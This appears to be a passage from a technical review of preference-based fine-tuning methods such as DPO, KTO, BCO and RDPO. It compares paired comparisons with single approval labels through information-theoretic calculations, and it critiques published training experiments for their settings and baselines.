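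The theorem assumes that every prompt has many labeled responses. If each prompt has only one, the training loss can be zero even though the model has learned nothing. This happens when V(x) equals the reward of the single labeled response to x and the policy stays at the reference policy. As with identification, learning from one response per prompt works only if V changes smoothly between similar prompts.

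Binary labels raise a second difficulty if a thumbs-up is represented as a reward of 1, as Richemond and colleagues suggest. Squared error is lowest at the average, so DRO would then treat the approval rate as the reward, whereas under the threshold model the reward is the log-odds of approval. The approval rates of the two responses to the easy prompt differ by only 0.15, and DRO at β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 0.54. For the hard prompt, the difference is 0.33 and the probability is 0.58. DRO correctly maximises the approval rate minus a penalty for drift, which a developer may well want. But DPO has a different target, and lowering β cannot make the two methods agree on both prompts at once. Cross-entropy with a learned V(x) added to the implicit reward would restore DPO's target, by the same argument from normalisation.

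This table gives the probability of the better response under each loss, with β = 1:

| Training method | Easy prompt (95% and 80% approval) | Hard prompt (50% and 17% approval) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on comparisons | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cross-entropy, no offset | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Cross-entropy, one shared offset | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy, correct offset per prompt | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
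| BCO, exact weights | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| DRO on log-odds of approval | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DRO on thumbs as 1 or 0 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Running two networks, one for the policy and one for V, is expensive, and Richemond and colleagues tried to do without the second. For any given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − s over the labeled responses to x. Substituting this average turns the loss into half the variance of r − s among responses to the same prompt. Nobody can estimate a variance from one observation, so the method needs at least two responses per prompt. With two, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant factor, the square of

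[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] − [s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂)]

and this is a pairwise loss, even though an annotator may have scored each response separately. Removing the offset algebraically, without learning it, brings back paired sampling. When only one response per prompt was available, Richemond and colleagues used the variance across a batch of different prompts as a substitute. The resulting method improved on the starting model but was less competitive than the version with a learned V.

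Their experiments used T5 language models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO with a learned V beat KTO in 63.4% of head-to-head judgements for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. The comparison favours DRO, however, because it received numerical scores, while KTO received only binary labels showing whether each score exceeded its batch average.

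A comparison within DRO tests prompt-level offsets more directly. In shorter runs of the smaller model, the version with a separate value for each prompt beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the version with a single value for the whole batch. It won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. Both versions used the same scores, so the extra information in scores cannot explain the difference. When the policy and V shared one network, the win rate against the starting model fell to 55.5%. The theorem guarantees the right optimum, but the architecture evidently has a large effect on how close training gets to it.

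### When DPO misses the target

DPO's guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. They favor A over both others, but no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three rates. DPO can only approximate the rates, and the approximation depends on which responses the developer samples.

When all three responses are sampled equally often, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives B a probability of 0.49 and A 0.39. B comes first because it beats C so often. If C makes up 10% of the sampled responses and A and B 45% each, the order reverses, with A at 0.49 and B at 0.39. At DPO's optimum, each response's predicted win rate against the sampled opponents matches its actual rate, so a response gains probability from opponents it beats easily. If the preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry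 model, the sampling frequencies would make no difference.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this invariance fragile. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), another pairwise loss, whose optimum has a simple formula. With β again as the price of drift,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response from the sampling distribution. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution ensures that IPO always ranks first a response that beats all the others. For any particular set of preferences that has such a winner, some distribution does, but choosing it requires knowledge of the preferences. The ranking is safe under any sampling if preferences are strongly transitive, which means that when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as either. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies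 this condition, while the example with a 60% win for A over C violates it.

IPO also shows that a pairwise loss does not guarantee DPO's target policy. On the easy prompt from the earlier example, IPO gives the better response a probability of 0.58 at β = 1, because it maximises a win rate, while the target policy maximises a reward. A developer might prefer to maximise the win rate, just as one might prefer DRO's approval rate.

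Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A would sum to zero if the model held. In the example they sum to 2.94. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples. They prove an upper limit on DPO's excess loss that combines triangle-curl with a term for the limits of the network, and a larger network can shrink only the second term. Under further assumptions that keep the log-odds bounded, they also prove that the excess loss is at least a positive constant times triangle-curl, so some error must remain.

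They separate this from a different failure, in which preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model but the policy is too restricted to represent the rewards behind them. Incomplete training matters too. Their calibration inequality bounds the shortfall in preference accuracy, meaning how often DPO's implicit rewards order a pair as the annotator did:

shortfall ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows accuracy to fall short by up to 14 percentage points. This accuracy measures changes relative to the reference policy, so even a perfect score does not guarantee that the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one.

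Single labels avoid preference cycles, because approval rates always put the responses in a consistent order, although the threshold model can fail in other ways. DPO and DRO both need coverage, since neither loss determines the probability of a response missing from the data.

All these results concern a fixed reference policy. Many developers train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new responses and sometimes to replace the reference policy. Resetting the reference changes the target, even with perfect Bradley–Terry comparisons. On the easy prompt, if the reference is reset between rounds, each round multiplies the odds of the better response by 4.75, taking its probability to 0.83 after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after three. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of IPO can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow,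 and they find similar behaviour in DPO.

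## How much one comparison tells against two single labels

Even with the right loss, a developer needs enough judgements to reach the target policy. An annotator who compares two responses has to read both, and could have given each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead. A fair test therefore sets one comparison against two single labels.

### Counting bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit. Two single labels have four possible outcomes, so together they supply at most two bits, twice the maximum for one comparison.

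But only some of those bits concern which response is better. Suppose annotators are perfectly consistent and approve half of all responses, and a developer samples two responses independently from the same model. Their labels carry two bits. Half the time the labels differ and show which response is better. The other half they agree, and either response is equally likely to be better. On average, the two labels therefore supply half a bit about the order, while a comparison supplies one bit. The labels' remaining 1.5 bits are mostly about where the responses fall relative to the approval threshold. If annotators approve 90% of responses, the two labels carry 0.94 bits, of which only 0.18 concern the order.

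Information about the overall level of the rewards does not help to rank two responses to the same prompt, since adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither their order nor the target policy. But the target policy also depends on the size of the gap between the rewards, and one bit about their order gives little information about that size. A different measure is needed to compare how much information paired comparisons and single labels give about the size of the gap.

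### Information about the size of the gap

*Fisher information* measures how sharply data respond to a small change in an unknown quantity. For a judgement that comes out "yes" with probability p, the information about a reward gap Δ is

I(Δ) = (dp/dΔ)² / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator is large if a slightly wider gap would noticeably change the answers, and the denominator is the variance of a single answer. Information adds up over independent judgements. With enough of them, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information, so a format with half the information per judgement needs twice as many judgements for the same precision. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this measure to choose which responses annotators should compare, favouring pairs that differ from those already seen and whose outcome is not obvious.

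The figures below are original calculations, not published results. They rest on the same idea as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which models a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a comparison between a response and a threshold. Suppose, as in Thurstone's simplest case, that an annotator perceives each response's reward with an independent Gaussian error of variance s². A comparison involves both errors, whose difference has variance 2s², so

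P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ(Δ / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When the gap is near zero, p is one half and the slope of the curve is 0.28/s. The information is then 0.28² / 0.25, or about 0.32, divided by s².

A single label sets one perceived reward against the threshold:

P(good) = Φ((r − τ) / s)

A single label involves only one error, so its probability curve is steeper than a comparison's. For a response exactly at a known, steady threshold, one label carries 0.64/s² of information about that response's reward, twice what a comparison carries about the gap between two rewards. But estimating the gap from labels requires estimating both rewards, and the variances of those two estimates add. Two labels, one on each response, therefore carry 0.32/s² about the gap, the same as one comparison.

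That tie depends on where the threshold lies. If both responses have an approval rate of 95%, two labels carry 0.11/s², and a developer needs nearly three pairs of labels to replace one comparison. If both responses are 3s above the threshold, with approval rates near 99.9%, two labels carry 0.007/s², and the developer needs about 44 pairs.

Comparisons also become less informative as their outcomes become more predictable. If the gap is 2s, the better response wins 92% of the time and a comparison carries 0.15/s² of information. Two labels carry 0.22/s² if the threshold is halfway between the responses, because each response is only s away from it. With a steady threshold at the midpoint, two labels are at least as informative as one comparison for any gap.

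A developer can look for thresholds that suit the responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) derives the Fisher information of a criterion in a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge checks one by one. Its method borrows from adaptive testing, which chooses exam questions to match the candidate. It estimates the quality of a group of responses and ranks the unchecked criteria by how informative they should be at the current estimate.

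Labels also do better relative to comparisons when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose a developer samples eight responses, all close to the threshold, and can collect either n comparisons spread evenly over the 28 possible pairs or 2n labels spread evenly over the responses. The labels estimate each gap with 4/7 of the variance that the comparisons give. Every label measures its response against the same threshold, so it helps estimate that response's gap with each of the other seven, while a comparison measures only one gap directly.

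### A threshold that moves

These results assume that every annotator has the same threshold. If thresholds instead vary around the level of the two responses with standard deviation t, labels from different annotators have error variance s² + t², while comparisons are unaffected because they don't involve a threshold. If one annotator labels both responses by the same standard, part of the variation cancels, because the annotator's strictness cannot explain why one response passed and the other failed. The table gives the information about a gap near zero, in units of 1/s².

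| Spread of thresholds | Two labels, different annotators | Two labels, same annotator | One comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| t = s | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| t = 2s | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

If thresholds vary as much as perceptions of a response do (t = s), one comparison gives as much information as two pairs of labels from separate annotators. Having the same annotator label both responses recovers half of the loss. When t = s, labels also lose their advantage on eight responses, and comparisons do slightly better.

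The logistic formulas for the two formats implicitly assume something like the middle row. They use the same curve for comparing a response with a threshold as for comparing it with another response, so they treat the threshold as adding as much noise as a second response would. The estimate that ranking the two sleep answers takes 72 labels or 11 comparisons depends on that assumption. The difference would be smaller if annotators' thresholds were steadier.

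When both responses are far from the average threshold, variation in the threshold makes two labels more informative, but not by much. If both responses are 3s above a fixed threshold, two labels carry 0.007/s² of information. If thresholds vary around the same average with t = s, the labels carry 0.027/s², still less than a tenth of what one comparison carries.

We need data to tell which case describes real annotators. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* gives each format its own signal quality, a multiplier on the difference in reward, and cites earlier evidence that a single model of this kind fits human ratings and comparisons well as long as the two qualities can differ. In the calculation above, one comparison is as informative as two well-placed labels when its signal quality is 0.71 times theirs, and more informative when it is higher. Binary judgements cannot determine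 both the scale of the rewards and the two signal qualities, because doubling all the rewards and halving both qualities predicts the same data. But this rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the qualities, and the choice of format depends on that ratio.

Comparisons can lose this advantage when annotators are careless. In Xing's model, inattention shrinks the reward gap that an annotator perceives, and the information in a comparison near a 50–50 split is proportional to the square of attention. An annotator who perceives a quarter of the gap therefore provides a sixteenth of the information, so a developer would need 16 times as many comparisons to estimate a small gap equally well.

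### Asking people to score or to compare

Shah and colleagues tested numerical scoring against paired comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants to either score items or compare them in pairs. Participants judged the areas of circles, people's ages in photographs, distances between American cities, the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph, the pitch of piano notes, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of image search results.

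To make the two groups' answers comparable, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a participant had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For taglines and search results, which had none, the "error" is the rate at which participants disagreed with one another.

The 2014 paper reports that direct comparisons had fewer errors than converted scores in all seven tasks. For city distances, 17% of comparisons were wrong, against 46% of converted scores, and the median time was 84 seconds for comparing and 305 for scoring. But *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) lists different figures for several of the same tasks, and the later journal version repeats the new figures. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

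| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
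| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search relevance | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |

Most entries match, so the experiments appear to be the same, and the later figures are safer to use. They weaken the case for comparisons but don't overturn it. The gap for city distances shrinks from 29 points to 3, and scoring does slightly better than comparing for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's prose. Comparing is still faster in every task, but the times are for whole tasks, so they don't show how long a single judgement took.

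These experiments bear on the argument that scores must be better than comparisons because two scores give the order of the items, while the order doesn't give the scores. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that transforming data cannot add information about the quantity behind them. The argument assumes that people compare two items by scoring each and subtracting, in which case a comparison could never be worth more than the two scores.

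The theorem is correct, but people don't seem to compare items by scoring each one first. If they did, comparisons derived from their scores would be about as accurate as direct comparisons, but for circles and piano notes the derived comparisons had many more errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that scoring and comparing are different mental processes with different amounts of noise. Someone can see that one circle is larger without first estimating what percentage of its box each circle fills. The inequality still applies to the scores once a participant has written them down, but it doesn't limit what the participant could have reported if asked to compare.

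### When less noise makes up for a coarser answer

Fewer errors per judgement don't settle the matter, since a score can take a hundred values and a comparison only two. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how well each format can recover the quality of d items from n judgements. They use the *minimax risk*, the expected squared error of the best possible method in the case that is hardest for it. For scores with Gaussian noise of variance σ_c², spread evenly over the items, the risk per item is

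d · σ_c² / n

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, spread evenly over all pairs, with noise variance σ_o² and qualities between −B and B, the risk per item lies between

0.0008 κ · d · σ_o² / n  and  (5/κ²) · d · σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]. This factor shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise, because comparisons between very unequal items almost always come out the same way.

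Both risks scale with d/n, the number of items divided by the number of judgements. Collecting more data therefore improves both formats at the same rate, and the better choice depends only on the noise in each format and the range of qualities. Shah and colleagues recommend that a developer try both formats on a few items with known answers, measure the noise, and use comparisons if their noise is low enough.

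The theorem doesn't establish how low that is. Even at the largest possible κ, one quarter, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. The bounds guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when scores are about nine times as noisy, measured by standard deviation, and an advantage for scores only when comparisons are about 70 times as noisy. All realistic cases fall in between. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 paper that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

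Shah and colleagues also tested combining judgements from several people. They repeatedly drew five participants from each group, estimated the items' qualities, and rescaled the estimates to the range of the true values. The squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, and for spelling mistakes 0.358 and 0.350, a difference well within the uncertainty. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. For city distances, their rank correlation with the true order was 0.55, against 0.09 for scores.

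The 2014 paper attributes this pattern to noise in single judgements, which was much higher for distance scores than for distance comparisons. That explanation fits the revised figures less well. The advantage of comparisons is now smaller for distances (3 points) than for piano notes (9 points), yet combining comparisons helped far more with distances. The raw error rate may miss the errors that distort an average most, because it counts a slightly wrong score and one that is wrong by a thousand miles the same if both reverse the order.

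None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. A numerical score with error variance s² carries 1/s² of information about its item, so two scores carry 0.50/s² about the gap between two items. Reducing each score to good or bad leaves at most 0.32/s² when the gap is small. If people gave thumbs by forming a score and checking it against a threshold, thumbs would do worse than the scores in these experiments. But a thumb may be easier to give than a number from 0 to 100, just as a comparison was, so we can infer little about the noise in thumbs from the noise in scores. Annotation studies that train models on the resulting judgements give more direct evidence.

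### What ratings add to comparisons

A developer can also collect both kinds of judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines each comparison with a *rating gap*, the difference between the numerical ratings of the preferred and rejected responses.

Their method Ratings DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss:

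L = −E log σ( [s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l)] − λ[q(x,y_w) − q(x,y_l)] )

Here s is the implicit reward, q is the rating, and λ sets how much the developer trusts the ratings. With λ = 1 and ratings of 9 and 4, the gradient of the loss stays large until the preferred response's implicit reward is about 5 higher than the other's. With ratings of 9 and 8.5, it stays large only until the difference is about 0.5. Ordinary DPO treats the two pairs identically.

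A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a penalty to the DPO loss for any mismatch between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap:

( [q(x,y_w) − q(x,y_l)] − [s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l)] )² / (2V)

V is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps, so noisier ratings count for less. Because the two parts of the loss are separate, ML-RDPO can also use comparisons that have no ratings.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly improve the guarantee. Apart from constants and a factor for the size of the policy class, the known bound on how far DPO falls short of the best policy is

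√(C · R² · e^(4R) / N)

where N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, and C grows when the data cover the relevant responses poorly. With ratings, the bound for ML-RDPO becomes

√(C · (R² + V) / N)

The exponential dependence on R is gone. RDPO's bound depends on the smaller of DPO's error and the error in the ratings. So if the developer chooses λ well, RDPO's guarantee is no worse in order of magnitude than DPO's, even with poor ratings. These bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that DPO needs exponentially many comparisons. Viano and colleagues report that other researchers conjecture that it does when training on a fixed dataset.

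Fisher information shows how an exponential could arise, because each comparison carries less information about the reward gap as the gap grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between responses with a reward gap of 1 carries 0.197 units of information about the gap, so about 20 comparisons estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. For a gap of 5, the better response wins 99.3% of the time, each comparison carries only 0.0066 units, and the same precision takes about 600 comparisons. For a gap of 10, it takes about 88,000. Four differences between the responses' ratings, each with a variance of 1, would give that precision in all three cases. Single labels help a little at large gaps. With a threshold halfway across the gap of 5, about 114 pairs of labels are enough, because neither response is so far from the threshold that its label is almost certain.

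Such precision is often unnecessary. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability, the target policy gives the better one a probability of 99.3% for a reward gap of 5 and over 99.99% for a gap of 10. The difference between these gaps matters most when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a version of UltraFeedback whose ratings came from GPT-4. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. In all six tests, a method that used both ratings and comparisons beat DPO and the other methods that used only one kind of judgement. RDPO came first in three tests, ML-RDPO in two, and an older method called RPO in one.

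When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely changed at λ = 1 but fell quickly at λ = 4. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half of the training pairs had no ratings. But both methods were sensitive to their settings. The Zephyr model's AlpacaEval win rate was 15.1% before training and rose to about 23.4% with the best settings of each method. RDPO with λ = 0.1, the setting closest to DPO, lowered it to 11.7%, which suggests that DPO was a weak baseline on this model.

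In the experiments, RDPO also differed from DPO in more than the amount of information it used. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO with λ = 1 counts every reward twice, which has the same effect on the target policy as halving β. Both methods ran at β = 0.1, so RDPO's policy could in effect move further from the reference policy, which may explain some of its advantage. Running DPO at β = 0.05 would separate the two explanations.

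In ML-RDPO, by contrast, the comparisons have little effect. At the best setting on Zephyr, V = 0.01, the penalty is so strong that the preference on a pair can raise the best-fitting implicit reward gap to at most 0.01 above the rating gap. ML-RDPO is then close to Distilled DPO, which fits the rating gaps alone with the same squared error. Distilled DPO scored lower, but Viano and colleagues trained it at one-tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, so its lower score is poor evidence that comparisons add anything to ratings.

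UltraFeedback cannot provide much evidence on that point because its pairs come from ratings. The experiments show that restoring the ratings is useful, but not that paying human annotators for ratings on top of comparisons would help as much.

Both RDPO and ML-RDPO use only the difference between the two ratings, so ratings of 9 and 8 have the same effect as ratings of 2 and 1. Their gains therefore come from knowing how strong a preference is, not from knowing the level that a single label records. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings as an open question.

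## Training experiments that break pairs into single labels

Most public preference data consists of comparisons, so to test a single-label method, researchers usually split the comparisons into labels, then train one model on the labels and another on the original comparisons. Both models learn from the same judgements, so any difference between them comes from the loss or from how the researchers ran the training.

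### KTO against DPO on the same judgements

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested a cruder method than KTO, giving every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response a reward of −1. They trained on these rewards with a simplified version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The data combined three human preference datasets, Anthropic-HH, SHP and OpenAssistant. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with preferred answers from the datasets. The cruder method did as well as DPO on every model except the largest Llama.

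After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT led to rambling answers and invented conversations, while KTO kept answers roughly as long as before.

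The ties at small sizes are weak evidence, because two methods that barely change a model will look alike even if one is better. Four of the seven models had at most 7 billion parameters, and for those, preference training of any kind gave virtually no improvement over SFT alone.

The most cited result comes from a different model, a version of Mistral-7B called Zephyr that had already been through SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it with each method for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, TydiQA contains questions in several languages, and AlpacaEval reports a win rate as judged by GPT-4.

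| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, and it kept most of that lead when trained on only one response from each pair. On TydiQA, KTO did worse than DPO when trained on both responses, but not when trained on only one.

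Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's own in 60.0% of cases, and the KTO model's in 65.2%. Keeping only one response per prompt removed 72% of KTO's training data but lowered its win rate only to 63.1%. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points either way, so KTO with the reduced data is roughly level with DPO.

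The difference was larger when people judged the answers. Workers at an annotation company compared each model's answers with the dataset's on 214 prompts, after the researchers removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a significant difference. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of individual judgements, so the automatic scores elsewhere in these experiments are a rough guide to what people prefer.

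### What remains after the partner is gone

To test whether KTO was benefiting from paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B after discarding a growing share of the good examples, up to 90%, while keeping all the bad ones. With 90% discarded, there was one good example for every ten bad, and most bad examples no longer had a partner. KTO, with the weight on good examples raised to 13.33, still outperformed DPO trained on the full set. From this and the runs with one response per prompt, they concluded that KTO's performance did not come from paired data. They argued that OpenAssistant with one response per prompt resembles naturally unpaired data because contributors wrote each response independently of the others.

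But only the responses were independent. Each remaining label still came from a comparison, even if the losing response was later deleted from the file.

The earlier example of a chatbot with two styles shows how much this matters. Style A was better on both easy and hard prompts, but the pooled thumbs ratings favoured B because the chatbot used A mostly for hard prompts. Suppose annotators instead compare an A answer with a B answer to every prompt, and A wins 69% of the time on easy prompts and 61% on hard ones. A researcher then splits the comparisons and keeps one response per prompt, chosen so that 80% of the A answers kept are again to hard prompts and 80% of the B answers are to easy ones. Of the answers kept, 63% of A's and 32% of B's are labelled "good".

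The same imbalance reversed the ranking from thumbs ratings, and here every pair has been split. A still ranks higher because the annotator's comparison already adjusted each label for difficulty. Split labels are like marks graded on a curve within each class. Someone can pool those marks from an easy class and a hard one without knowing which is which, but that doesn't show that raw marks would work as well.

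A program formed UltraFeedback's pairs from scores. "Good" still means better than another response to the same prompt, so a response that scored 3 out of 5 can be "good" on a hard prompt while one that scored 4 is "bad" on an easy one. The pairing step therefore adjusted the labels for prompt difficulty.

These experiments show that a developer who already has comparisons can learn from them without a pairwise loss, perhaps even after discarding half of the responses. They leave open whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from people who saw only one answer would have worked as well.

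### Why KTO might have won

If the labels came from the same comparisons that DPO used, better information can't explain KTO's lead. An ablation suggests that the shape of the loss may explain it. Replacing the sigmoid in KTO's loss with its logarithm turns the loss into cross-entropy. Like DPO's loss, and unlike KTO's usual bounded loss, cross-entropy has a gradient that does not vanish on examples that strongly contradict the model. This version of KTO still uses single labels and a pointwise loss, but it scores within 2.5 points of DPO on all four tests in the table, and within one point on three.

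These results suggest that most of KTO's advantage on UltraFeedback came from the shape of its loss. The pairwise and pointwise versions of cross-entropy did about equally well, and the bounded loss beat both. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's success partly to its tolerance of noisy and contradictory preferences, which is consistent with this explanation. A natural next test is a bounded pairwise loss, which would show whether DPO could make the same gain while still using pairs.

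The number of training steps could also matter. All the experiments used batches of 32 examples, and for DPO an example is a pair. Splitting the pairs gives KTO twice as many examples, and therefore twice as many updates per pass through the data. The run with one response per prompt removes this advantage, because it has as many examples as DPO has pairs. KTO's score on GSM8K falls from 53.5 to 50.0 in that run, so extra updates and extra responses together account for only a small part of its lead over DPO.

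Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used DPO's default learning rate for every method, to keep the comparison with earlier work simple, and this should have put KTO at a disadvantage. They find that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and for a model of 8 billion parameters they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, against DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. KTO was also sensitive to other settings. Changing the weight on good examples could shift its scores by as much as the differences between methods. Doubling the weight lowered its GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0, and halving it lowered its BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

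A more serious doubt concerns β, which was set to 0.1 for both KTO and DPO even though it means different things in the two losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* reports a search over settings on nearly the same task, training a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback after SFT on UltraChat. DPO did best with β = 0.005, a twentieth of the value in the KTO experiments.

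The difference in outcome is large. In the KTO experiments, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 6.4% to 7.8%. In the later search it raised a version of the score that corrects for answer length from 6.9% to more than 22%. The search also included a loss called APO-Zero:

L = −σ(s_w) + σ(s_l)

where s_w and s_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. KTO's loss on a split pair, with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, is [1 − σ(s_w)] + σ(s_l). The two differ only by a constant, so they train the same policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this version of KTO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 12.1% to 7.8%. After tuning, DPO beat APO-Zero, with the same base model and preference dataset.

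The two setups differ in details of SFT and evaluation, so this isn't a controlled reversal. Still, it makes an undertuned DPO baseline a likely reason for KTO's lead on AlpacaEval. It's unclear whether undertuning also explains the larger gap on GSM8K, because the search on Mistral used only AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

### BCO on paired data

Jung, Han and colleagues, who developed BCO, repeated the comparison with KTO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They used StableLM-2 (1.6 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) as base models, and Anthropic-HH and a version of UltraFeedback as paired datasets. Every prompt in these datasets has both a chosen and a rejected response, so the good and bad labels have the same mix of prompts. This makes BCO's weighting for prompt difficulty unnecessary, so the experiment isolates the effect of the loss function.

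On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate over the SFT model by about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy on the split labels also performed worse than DPO. Adding BCO's reward shift to cross-entropy improved results for both models on both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two cases, StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback.

The shift also reduced the gap between cross-entropy and the DPO loss during training, as intended. The two losses still reach their minimum at different policies, but these runs all made one pass through the data, so their results depend more on the direction of training than on the policy it would eventually reach.

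KTO may have had the wrong settings here, as DPO may have in the KTO paper's experiments. Every method ran with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one-fifth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. They advise a lower rate for smaller models, which might justify the choice for StableLM but hardly for Mistral. The result on Anthropic-HH shows that KTO doesn't automatically match DPO when the two share settings, but it is weaker evidence about how they compare when each has its best settings.

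The 2025 version of *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* extends the tests to four base models and again finds that BCO performs about as well as DPO on paired data. Counting the log-sigmoid version of KTO, pointwise cross-entropy with some kind of movable zero point comes close to DPO on split pairs in three comparisons.

### When the prompt predicts the label

In BCO's second set of experiments, Jung and colleagues removed the balance between prompts. They took two kinds of task from UltraFeedback, conversations from ShareGPT and academic language tasks from FLAN. For some prompts they kept both responses. For the rest, they kept only the chosen response for ShareGPT prompts and only the rejected response for FLAN prompts. They varied b, the share of training examples whose prompt had both responses.

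At b = 0.25, a quarter of the examples come from complete pairs, split evenly between the two tasks, so 87.5% of the ShareGPT labels are good and 87.5% of the FLAN labels are bad. A model could predict most of the labels correctly by recognising the task, without learning anything about which response is better.

On the FLAN task, KTO and BCO without weighting both did worse than the SFT model they started from, while full BCO, which includes the weighting, stayed above it throughout. This is direct evidence that an uneven mix of prompts can make training on single labels harmful, and that a method which takes the prompt into account can limit the damage. The FLAN experiment also resembles real feedback more closely than KTO's experiment on Llama-7B, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded good examples at random. Random discarding changes the overall balance of labels but leaves that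 balance the same, on average, across all kinds of prompt.

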